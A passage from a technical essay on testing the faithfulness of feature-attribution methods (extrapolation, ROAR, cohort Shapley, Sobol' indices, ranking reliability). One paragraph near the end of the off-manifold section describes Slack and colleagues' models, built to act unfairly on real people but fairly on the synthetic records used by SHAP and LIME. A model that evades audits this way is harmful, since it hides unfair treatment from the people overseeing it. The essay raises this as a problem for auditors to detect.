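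This fivefold fall is the difference between two definitions of importance, not the size of the extrapolation error. The calculation uses the true formula, which is right everywhere, and under marginal redrawing the value stays at 0.1667. When Borgonovo and colleagues trained models on these data and shuffled X1 and X2 freely, the linear regression and the neural network gave values close to 0.1667, the correct marginal answer. Only the forest's value was higher. Their networks explained about 99 per cent of the variance and evidently extrapolated well, unlike those of Hooker and Mentch, so neural networks do not all extrapolate badly.

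To keep shuffled records realistic, Borgonovo and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Convert each feature to normal scores, so that its lowest values become the lowest values of a standard normal distribution, and so on upwards.
2. Predict the scores of the chosen feature from those of all the others, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals, which are the parts the regression did not predict, among the records.
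4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new record.
5. Convert the result back to the original scale.

A loan applicant's new savings would then be the amount typical of someone with the same other features, adjusted by how far another applicant's savings were above or below the amount typical for that applicant. The last step keeps every value within the range seen in the data. If the features are jointly normal once each is converted to normal scores (a *Gaussian copula*), the new records follow the same joint distribution as the old ones. In the simulation, the procedure brought the results for the linear regression and the network close to the conditional values, while the results for the forest varied more. However, the simulated features had a Gaussian copula by design, and real data may not.

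Another of their indices stays near the data and changes the question less. It divides each feature's range into narrow intervals, moves the feature from one end of an interval to the other only in records that already fall in that interval, and averages the squared slopes. The steps are short, so the altered records stay close to real ones. At a correlation of 0.9, this index gave X1 and X2 the same importance as X3, X4 and X5, in line with their coefficients. Hooker and Mentch point out that local methods can miss a jump in the output at a threshold away from the observed data. This index has the same weakness, because small steps from real records will not cross such a threshold.

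### A house worth minus a million dollars

Borgonovo and colleagues also analysed the Boston housing data, which describe 506 neighbourhoods by 13 features. A linear regression with pairwise interactions predicted prices best, explaining 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. Under free shuffling, its most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with an importance of about 220. The restricted procedure reduced this to 0.72 and the importance of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. Access to highways and the property tax rate became the two most important features.

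The value of 220 is suspicious even without the comparison. It implies a total index of 110 before normalization, but the prices have a variance of only 84, and an input drawn from the real distribution cannot account for more than the total variance. The interaction terms are a likely cause. *Variable importance without impossible data* plots these two features and notes that at least one of them is always near its default value, so the data contain almost no information about the coefficient of their product. Shuffling creates neighbourhoods where both are high, and the model then multiplies this poorly determined coefficient by a larger product than any it was fitted to. So a regression extrapolates reliably only if its formula remains right outside the data, as it did in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

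SHAP had the same problem with this model. It gave the property tax rate an attribution equivalent to $448,000 for a house with an actual price of $8,800 and a predicted price of $6,000. One of the predictions used to calculate that attribution was a price of minus $1 million.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall from 220 to 0.72 is due to extrapolation, because nobody knows the true function and conditional redrawing lowers importance anyway. The result also depends on which restriction is used. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a second restriction based on "knockoffs" (synthetic features that imitate the dependence among the real ones), and it reduced the 220 only to 54, which is 75 times the result of the first.

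They conclude that extrapolation had a low impact on the neural network, but also report that free shuffling inflated the importance of highway access by about 300 per cent relative to one restricted method and 200 per cent relative to the other. These statements can both be true if "impact" refers to the ranking, since highway access and the tax rate ranked highest under every method. Some inflation would also appear without any extrapolation error if these two features are strongly correlated.

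### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the retraining test ROAR as a remedy for extrapolation. They replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, then trained new networks from scratch. Testing 18 attribution methods on three image collections, with five runs of each setting, required training about 1,350 networks.

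Their best evidence for retraining comes from random masks. ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. After 90 per cent of the pixels were removed at random, its accuracy was 0.5 per cent without retraining and 63.53 per cent with it. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it. Blücher and colleagues found that when removing random pixels is enough to destroy the output, deletion tests hardly separate good attributions from bad ones.

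The main objection, stated in *GANMEX* (2020), is that ROAR no longer measures the original model. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They add that retraining can hide the importance of redundant features until every copy has been removed.

Hooker and colleagues' validation experiment shows how much the original and retrained models can differ. They generated data with 16 features, all of which carried a shared noise term in differing amounts and four of which also carried a signal. They removed features from a least-squares model in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carried no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the features that carried the signal. They count this as a success for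 ROAR because it gave a bad ranking a bad score.

But the least-squares solution gives weight to the 12 signal-free features because the model uses them to estimate and subtract the shared noise. When they are replaced with constants, the original model can no longer remove the noise, though a retrained model can cancel it by comparing the four remaining features with one another. The test without retraining was therefore correct about the original model, while ROAR measured a property of the data.

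Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an even simpler case. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. If a model relies on the second feature, a faithful attribution marks that feature as important. ROAR removes it and retrains, the new model learns the label perfectly from the first feature, and the faithful attribution fails the test. An attribution that always marks the first feature gets the best possible score, whichever feature the original model uses.

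Song and colleagues also found that ROAR tends to give better scores to blurry attributions. Blurring a finished heatmap with a Gaussian filter improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal rates, even though the filter uses only the heatmap and so cannot add information about the model. This is weaker evidence against ROAR than it seems, because smoothing may bring a noisy heatmap closer to the truth, just as averaging noisy measurements often improves an estimate without adding information.

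Their comparison of two random masks is more convincing, because neither mask depends on a model. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent with half the pixels removed at random, but 28 per cent with a single random rectangle of the same area removed. An attribution can therefore gain a large advantage just by marking compact regions.

### Hiding the mask, or getting the model used to it

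The mask can also affect ROAR by revealing the class. If an attribution outlines a bird, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognize. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces this leak with a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise. A network trained to detect the replaced pixels did much worse with this method than with a fixed colour. Test results with and without retraining then agreed well enough that the paper recommends skipping retraining, which avoids most of the computation and keeps the test on the original model.

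As with inpainting, removal is less complete when the mask is less visible. Two versions of a test can also agree and both be wrong. Blurring also tends to improve ROAD scores, as Gaussian filtering did in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) compromise between keeping the model and replacing it by fine-tuning a copy on randomly masked inputs and testing all attributions on that copy. The random masks do not depend on any attribution, so their shapes cannot reveal an explanation's outline during training, and one fine-tuning run is enough for every method.

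The test also removes no more of an image than the maximum removed during fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning removed up to 10 per cent of an image's 1,000 pixels, and that an attribution marks 400 pixels as important. A setting that removes half of the marked pixels would remove 200, but the cap is 100, so the tester removes a random 100 of the 400.

Zheng and colleagues created a known correct ranking by mixing more and more random noise into an attribution, so that each version should score worse than the last. The table gives the rank correlation between this correct order and the order each test produced when it removed important pixels. A value of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

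| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal, original model | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, original model | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity (random partial removal, fine-tuned model) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

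F-Fidelity did best, but in three of the four columns random partial removal did equally well without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement on these images therefore came from removing fewer pixels in a random pattern. Fine-tuning made a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity was still far from perfect.

ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order in that case, so the noisiest heatmaps scored best. Noise presumably breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth regions, so a preference for compact regions would have moved the scores towards the correct order. Some other error, perhaps leakage through the masks, must have outweighed that preference.

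The objection to ROAR also applies to F-Fidelity, though less strongly. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original weights and probably stays closer to the original model than a network trained from scratch. But it has learned to handle missing features, and it may do so by relying on different ones.

Transformers process an image as a set of patches, so patches can be removed without filling in replacement values. One masking method in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* blocks the chosen patches inside the attention computation, so that they contribute nothing to the result. This avoids the artificial colour, but a model trained only on complete images has still never processed one with patches missing.

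### Using only real records

*Variable importance without impossible data* avoids unusual inputs by never altering a record. Its method, *cohort Shapley*, needs a rule for which values of each feature count as similar to those of the record whose prediction is being explained. For a loan applicant, an analyst could start with all past applicants, then keep only those with a similar income, then those who also have similar savings, and so on. After each step, the analyst records the remaining applicants' average prediction. A feature's contribution is the change in this average when the analyst filters on that feature, averaged over all orders of the features.

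The paper illustrates what this rules out with three yes-or-no features and a function that equals 1 only for the combination (1, 1, 0) and 0 otherwise. If all eight combinations are equally common, the cohort Shapley values for the record (0, 0, 0) are −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. If (1, 1, 0) is impossible, the function is 0 for every real record, and all three values are 0. A marginal method would still create the impossible record and assign credit for it.

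Cohort Shapley needs a model's predictions but not the model itself, so the researchers could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race was not an input to the tool, but the method still attributed part of the tool's errors to race. In data on 5,278 defendants from Florida, learning that a defendant was Black lowered the expected difference between actual and predicted reoffending by 3.6 percentage points on average, and learning that a defendant was white raised it by 5.4. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less than predicted. The researchers warn that the data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS.

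This method also has drawbacks. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) develops an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of records times the number of features, and applies it to a chemistry problem with 1,024 features. Someone must also decide what counts as similar, and with many features the groups of similar records soon shrink to a single record. No two photographs match pixel for pixel, so on raw images the method would have almost nothing to average. Because the method uses only predictions for real records, it cannot distinguish two models that agree on all of them.

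### Training on the test's own masks

A developer who has not yet trained the model can include masked inputs in training from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring masked text. For an attribution to be faithful, they require its scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changing the input. The changes must also belong to a "training-supported intervention family", meaning that the developers trained the model on such changes or explicitly regularized it for them.

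During training, the developers replace each token (a word or part of a word) in a block of text with a special mask token at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mask token is therefore a reference value that the model has learned to treat as missing information. This also makes every number of masked tokens in the block equally likely. Within a block, training therefore covers the masks of the other features in the same proportions as a Shapley value does when it averages over them.

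Even when a model is trained on masked inputs, some attribution methods use inputs outside its training data. Madsen and colleagues compute integrated gradients along a straight line from the numerical representation of the mask token to that of the real token, and describe this as a path of states the model was trained on. But by their own account, each token in training is either masked or intact. Training therefore covers only the two ends of the path, and the blends in between are outside the training data, as a half-black photograph is for an image classifier.

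Training on masked inputs also implicitly determines what a test measures, because the model learns to predict from whatever features remain. In the previous section's example, where the true function is X1 and X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with it, a well-trained model given a mask in place of X1 should return 0.9 · X2, the conditional average. Masking then amounts to conditional replacement. Fine-tuning on masks moves a model toward the same behavior, and retraining and cohort Shapley also measure what the remaining features can predict. A tester who adopts any of these remedies to avoid extrapolation therefore gives up some or all of the marginal question.

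Training with masks doesn't help with auditing a model that someone else has already trained without them. Its effect on performance is also hard to isolate. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, but it differs from them in much more than its masks.

### The case for off-manifold inputs

All these remedies treat the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs as a nuisance, but the model does produce those outputs, and an explanation of it may have to account for them. Hama and colleagues prefer to use real data, but they list this choice among the properties on which people can reasonably disagree.

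A model in use will receive readings from broken sensors, corrupted images and strange values that people enter deliberately. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor starts to report zero should feed the model zeros, even if they are very unlike the training data. Retraining the model first would not answer the question, because the engineer would then be testing a different model from the one in use.

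Off-manifold inputs may also be the only way to find out whether a model uses a feature. If two features always agree in the data, no realistic input can show which one the model uses. Under marginal replacement, however, a total index is 0 only if the model does not depend on the feature at all, a result that Borgonovo and colleagues cite. *Variable importance without impossible data* calls permutation importance a "one way diagnostic". If accuracy hardly changes even on strange inputs, the feature probably has a minimal role in the predictions, but a large change may be due to either the feature's role or poor extrapolation.

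Whether off-manifold inputs invalidate a faithfulness test depends on what the tester wants to claim. A lender who claims that its model ignores postcodes should test this by varying only the postcode, even if some of the resulting addresses do not exist. A doctor who asks which parts of a scan led a model to its diagnosis learns little from how the model responds to intensities that no scanner produces. Most deletion and insertion tests on images are closer to the doctor's case, and Picard and colleagues' measurements suggest that off-manifold inputs are a bigger problem for insertion than for deletion.

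Auditors may need to test models on both real and off-manifold inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that made unfair predictions for real people but fair ones for the synthetic records that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, generate. Both methods can make such a model look fair. Checking only real records would expose the unfair predictions, but it would miss a model that treats a protected feature and its close proxy as interchangeable except when the two disagree.

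## Can the tests rank attribution methods reliably?

Even when a tester has decided which altered inputs are acceptable, two faithfulness tests can rank the same attribution methods differently. The cause may be sampling error, if the tester used too few images, masks or features. The tests may also measure different things, or one of them may favour a method that uses the same operation as the test. Collecting more data helps only with sampling error.

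### How sensitivity analysts check for sampling error

*Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models* (Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener, 2016) defines separate convergence criteria for index values, input rankings, and the screening of inputs into influential and negligible ones. These can need very different sample sizes. For X1 + 3 · X2 · X3, a sample of 100 rows gives the total index of X2 a standard error of about 0.14. The analyst would know the index only roughly, but would almost always correctly rank X2 above X1. X2 and X3 cannot be ranked at any sample size, because their true indices are equal.

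Analysts often use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval. They draw rows from the existing sample with replacement, recalculate the indices, and repeat this many times, which takes no new model runs.

Another check is to add a dummy input that the model never uses. Its first-order index should be 0, but the estimate usually isn't. Replacing the dummy's column in matrix A leaves every output unchanged, so the estimate is the chance covariance between the outputs for A and B. With 1,000 rows, the estimate is typically about 0.03 above or below 0, and a real input with an estimate of that size may have no effect either. The check doesn't work for total indices calculated with Jansen's formula, which gives a dummy exactly 0 at any sample size.

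In a faithfulness test, a random ranking of the features or a heatmap made without the model can serve as the dummy. Many studies include a random ranking, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) cites four earlier studies that reported only average scores and ignored the variation between images.

### Do different images give the same ranking?

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a method that psychologists use to check whether different examiners give the same marks. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the attribution methods. The statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is

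α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images' rankings.

The experiment used one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network, on 10,000 images. The highest α was 0.48, for a test that removed the most relevant pixels first, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. For a test that correlated the attribution scores with the effects of removing single pixels, α was between 0.04 and 0.18. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

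Tomsett and colleagues rightly conclude that average scores are a poor guide to which method will do best on a new image, but the averages themselves can still be precise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over k images has a reliability of kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). For α = 0.04 and 10,000 images this is 0.998, and the confidence intervals around the average scores were very narrow. A low α also does not prove that the test is noisy, since different methods may really be better at explaining different images. Repeating the test on the same image with new random replacements would help to distinguish such differences from noise.

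Sampling error cannot explain two other results. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, so that a slow fall in the output was good, the ranking of the methods was nearly reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge detectors give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Testing more images would therefore have confirmed the edge detector's advantage.

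For each image, they also compared the drop in output from removing the most relevant pixels first with the drop from removing the least relevant first. A good attribution should make the first drop large and the second small. For SHAP, however, the two drops had a correlation of 0.77, probably because some images lose their classification easily whatever the order of removal. Blücher and colleagues later cancelled this effect by subtracting one curve from the other.

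Tomsett and colleagues used one small network in the experiment and claim only that tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) adopts α and tries to raise it by changing how the classifier is trained. But greater agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Including the edge detector raised α in the test that removed the most relevant pixels first, because the edge detector's rank was more consistent than the ranks of the real attribution methods.

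### Too few samples for too many features

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets and three kinds of model. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to tables.

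LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 200 altered copies per prediction. The datasets had 93 features on average and up to 1,776, and 200 outputs cannot determine 1,776 scores without further assumptions. Hama and colleagues, by comparison, used 120,000 samples to run Kernel SHAP on 38 features. Feature ablation needs only one run per feature to compute its scores exactly. If Kernel SHAP does badly under these conditions, the cause may be Shapley values themselves or too few samples.

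The same doubt applies to the finding that Kernel SHAP's scores changed far more than LIME's when the inputs changed slightly. If Kernel SHAP draws new masks on each run, its scores can change even when the input does not. Running it twice on the same input would show how much of the instability is sampling error. Pereira and colleagues report the lowest, average and highest score in each group of models. These indicate the spread but can't replace a confidence interval for the difference between two methods.

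### 116 features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, took more care over statistics. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They used these features to train *probes*, small classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive, and calculated attributions for the probes' outputs. Then they increased each feature inside the language model and measured the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

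The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its measured effect, across 116 features. An asterisk marks correlations that were still significant after correcting for multiple testing. The correction is needed because, with enough tests, some correlations will look significant by chance.

| Probe | Attribution method | Feature changed at the last token only | Feature changed at every token |
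|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | 0.241* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | 0.210 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | 0.152 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | 0.195 |

These correlations are weak. Even the highest, 0.279, accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance in the ranks, and with 116 features its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.44. On the neural probe, SHAP's correlation remained significant after the correction and that of gradient × input did not, but the difference between them, 0.08, is smaller than the standard error of either, so the data can't establish that SHAP is better.

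The results also depend on the setting. When the feature changed at every token, none of the neural probe's correlations remained significant after the correction. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushes the model towards "wonderful" or "awful", SHAP's correlations were close to zero or slightly negative, and none was significant. The linear probe's raw weights did much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

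Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried random sets of 20 features. One set gave the linear probe a correlation of −0.08, compared with 0.24 for all 116 features. Over ten sets, none of 150 tests remained significant after the correction, which they take as a sign that the results depend on which features are drawn. However, the linear probe's correlation averaged 0.26 over the ten sets, close to the value for all 116 features. The individual tests probably failed because 20 features are too few to detect such a weak correlation.

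On the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much more than any of them agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness, because similar methods can share the same errors.

Sampling error may not be the main reason for the low correlations. The attributions explained the probes, but the interventions tested effects on the language model's choice of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because they wanted to know whether the features mattered to the language model itself. A perfect explanation of a probe could still fail it if the probe and the language model use the features differently.

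### Opposite rankings without any sampling error

Shanklin and colleagues divide a test into comparisons, an assessment rule and an aggregation rule, which lets us see exactly where two tests differ. Comprehensiveness and a deletion curve both assess the drop in output, but they use different comparisons. Infidelity has a different assessment rule, which measures the error of a forecast.

They use an example small enough to check by hand to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. The model has four on-off features and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity averages over these four changes, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two top-scoring features.

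| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins one test. The first forecasts every single-feature change exactly, but keeping only its top two features leaves an output of 1. The third has the worst forecasts, yet removing its top two features lowers the output the most, from 20 to 1. Every number is exact, so the conflict would remain with unlimited data. (The first attribution is occlusion, and infidelity here removes one feature at a time, so its perfect score is guaranteed.)

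Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests all check accuracy about the model's behaviour, but check it for different claims. A list of scores can be read in several ways, so someone has to choose a reading based on how the explanation will be used, and justify the choice. They distinguish three kinds of justification, based on what the explanation is about, what rules govern it, and what purposes it serves.

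### Can the use of an explanation settle the choice?

Their case study is the Wells Fargo procedure, which explains loan denials by naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. The context fairly clearly favours a reference value close to the line between approval and denial. A denial notice explains why an applicant was refused instead of approved, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One of the methods that the official interpretation gives as an example also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference close to the line, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

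The context does not determine how to credit interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's predicted log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would remove all 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

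Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither.

The argument from context is convincing for the reference value, where the regulation and the notice's purpose support the same choice. It helps less with general benchmarks, which compare attribution methods on photographs with no particular user in mind. The designers' choices determine which claim such a benchmark tests, and a method that makes a different claim may rank lower even if it is accurate.

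### Sobol' indices as an attribution method

Researchers have also used sensitivity analysis to produce attributions. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, explain an image classifier's prediction as follows:

1. Divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid, which gives 121 cells.
2. Draw two sets of 32 masks from a quasi-random sequence. Each mask gives every cell a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the cell fades towards a reference colour.
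3. Make a set of hybrid masks for each cell, as in the standard sampling scheme for Sobol' indices.
4. Run the classifier on all the masked images, which takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs.
5. Calculate each cell's total index with Jansen's formula and enlarge the grid into a heatmap.

A total index is never negative, so the heatmap shows where masking affects the output but not whether a cell supports the predicted class. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that takes the sign from occlusion, but it did worse on both tests below. The scores are for the classifier ResNet50V2 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

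| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol' index | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.264 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.546 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.524 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.154 |

The total index came first on deletion but well behind RISE and Grad-CAM on insertion. On the other three classifiers, it had the best deletion score among methods that need only the model's outputs, but integrated gradients, which also needs gradients, did better. Fel and colleagues emphasize deletion because insertion rewards methods that explore images close to the reference. But their own masks fade each cell halfway on average, so they do not stay close to the original photograph either.

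The lead over integrated gradients on ResNet50V2 is only 0.002, and the published table has no confidence intervals. If the scores varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, each average would have a standard error of about 0.002, though comparing the methods image by image might be more precise. Occlusion did worse than a random order on deletion for all four classifiers. This is surprising because occlusion measures the effect of removals directly, and it may indicate a problem with the method's set-up.

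Fel and colleagues checked whether their heatmaps had converged, using a coarser 7 by 7 grid and another classifier. Their heatmaps from 1,000 runs had a rank correlation of 0.8 with those from 10,000 runs, and this rose to 0.97 after 7,000 runs. For RISE, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.73. The low correlation after 7,000 runs suggests that RISE had not converged by 10,000 either, so the 10,000-run heatmaps used for comparison were probably still noisy.

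Sampling error also complicates their evidence that interactions matter. Heatmaps of first-order indices scored 0.170 on deletion, worse than the 0.121 for total indices. But 32 masks per set are very few for estimating a first-order index. For a cell with an index of 0.01 and no interactions, a rough calculation assuming ordinary random masks gives the first-order index a standard error of about 0.035, even ignoring error common to all cells. The same calculation gives about 0.0025 for the total index. Quasi-random masks may reduce both errors, but the first-order heatmaps could still have scored worse largely because they were noisier. A larger sample would show whether the gap remains.

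### What does a win show when method and test both use masks?

The total-index method and the deletion test both mask parts of an image and record the output. Fel and colleagues' experiment with film reviews shows how much this similarity can affect scores. They explained classifications by the language model BERT, then scored the explanations by deleting up to 20 words in order of importance. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, scored 0.531, where lower is better. The signed Sobol' method, which removes random words, did worse than occlusion when its masks removed half the words on average (0.598) or 10 per cent (0.553), but slightly better when they removed 5 per cent (0.527).

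With the same model and the same formula for the index, the method first lost to occlusion, then narrowly beat it when its masks were made more like the first steps of the test. Fel and colleagues explain that removing half the words often removed the critical ones. That is a good reason to use masks that remove fewer words if the user wants to know how small changes affect a real review. But someone who wants to know which words matter in a heavily shortened review might prefer the original masks, even though the method scores worse on this test with them.

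Pereira and colleagues found a clearer case. Their main faithfulness test correlates features' scores with the change in output from altering each feature. Feature ablation measures almost the same thing, and its average correlation ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across groups of models, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the shared procedure inflated feature ablation's result. On their other faithfulness test, which removes features cumulatively in order of importance, the three methods' averages never differed by more than about 0.04 within a group.

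If a method and a test use the same masks and reference values, a win mainly confirms that the method calculated the quantity the test measures. This helps to find software errors or check whether 200 samples were enough, but it gives no reason to prefer that quantity to another.

A win means more if the method has to predict the effects of masks it has not used, and more still if the test removes features differently from the method. In You's bird experiment, occlusion did far worse once the test removed the parts differently. However, a method can also lose because the new kind of removal changes what the test measures, so a lower score doesn't by itself prove that the earlier win was meaningless.

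Tests with people avoid this circularity, but they measure usefulness instead of faithfulness. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel reports that attribution methods, including the Sobol' method, helped users identify biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones.

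## What would a better-grounded faithfulness metric look like?

A test can only confirm that an attribution contains the quantity the test measures, so a tester should first decide which quantity matters. Sensitivity analysts do this by choosing a *setting*, a question precise enough to determine which index to use.

### Choosing the question

Saltelli and colleagues call the search for the most influential inputs *factor prioritisation*, and the search for inputs that can safely stay fixed *factor fixing*. Iooss and Prieur list a third setting, *variance cutting*, which is the search for inputs to fix so that the output variance falls to a target.

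*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) describes prioritisation as a bet on which input's true value, if learned, would reduce the output variance the most. The first-order index gives the expected reduction for one input, and the closed index gives it for a group of inputs.

Suppose a loan officer doubts an applicant's figures, and each figure is equally likely to be the stated value or the average. This matches the fair-coin masks in the loan example, where the score has a variance of 154. If the officer has time to verify two figures, the best choice is years in the job and savings, with a closed index of 125/154, or 0.81. Years in the job and income come second, with 0.78. The officer can safely leave missed payments unchecked, because their total index is 0.06. If verification has to remove at least 90 per cent of the variance, the officer must check three figures, because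 no pair is enough.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness as indices

Two of the standard faithfulness tests resemble these indices. Sufficiency is the drop in output when the tester keeps only a group of features, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester removes that group. Removing a group is the same as keeping the rest, so a group's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency of the remaining features. In the loan example, the comprehensiveness of years and savings is 34, which is also the sufficiency of income and missed payments.

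The variance indices have a matching link, since the relation between one input's total index and the closed index of the others also holds for groups:

T(group) = 1 − closed index(rest)

Comprehensiveness thus resembles the group's total index. Sufficiency resembles 1 minus the group's closed index, because sufficiency measures what is lost and the closed index measures what is explained. This correspondence is inferred from the definitions and is not a published theorem about faithfulness tests.

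Choosing which features to keep and choosing which to fix are the same decision. If a user keeps the top k features and fixes the rest, the closed index of the kept features and the total index of the fixed ones always add up to 1. Removing the top k features is a different test from keeping them, and an attribution can do well on one and badly on the other.

The resemblance is limited because sufficiency and comprehensiveness each compare two outputs, while the indices average over many. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 whether both features are present or both are removed, so the pair's comprehensiveness is 0. But the pair's total index is 1, because nothing else affects the output.

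The tests also use signed changes. DeYoung and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness is negative if the model becomes more confident after the removal. Sufficiency can also be negative, as it was on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. The words selected by LIME had an average sufficiency of −0.154, so the model was on average more confident with those words alone than with the whole passage. Since lower is better, this selection scores better than one that preserves the prediction exactly. A variance index cannot be negative, and a change in either direction does not by itself improve the score.

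But variance discards information that the signed tests keep. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if keeping it preserves the output, and necessary if removing it makes the output uninformative. Suppose one model needs both of two features and another needs either one. Each feature is necessary but not sufficient in the first model, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness at the original input distinguish the two models, but with fair-coin masks each feature has a closed index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3 in both.

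A tester can tell the two models apart by also using masks that keep more of the input. If a mask keeps each feature with probability 0.9, a single feature's closed index is 0.47 in the first model and 0.09 in the second. The output variance is 0.15 in the first and 0.01 in the second, because removing only one feature doesn't change the second model's output. A metric based on variance should therefore use more than one keep probability and report the output variance as well as the shares.

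### Assembling the metric

The following procedure tests several attributions of one prediction:

1. Name the output, the features, and the number of features, k, that the user will keep or remove.
2. Declare the probability of keeping each feature and the rule for replacing a removed one. Use the same choices for every attribution.
3. Draw N random masks as set A and N more as set B, and run the model on all of them.
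4. For each attribution, take the top k features as a group. Copy A, replace the group's columns with those from B, and run the model on these hybrid masks. Comparing the hybrid outputs with those for A gives the group's total index, and comparing them with those for B gives its closed index.
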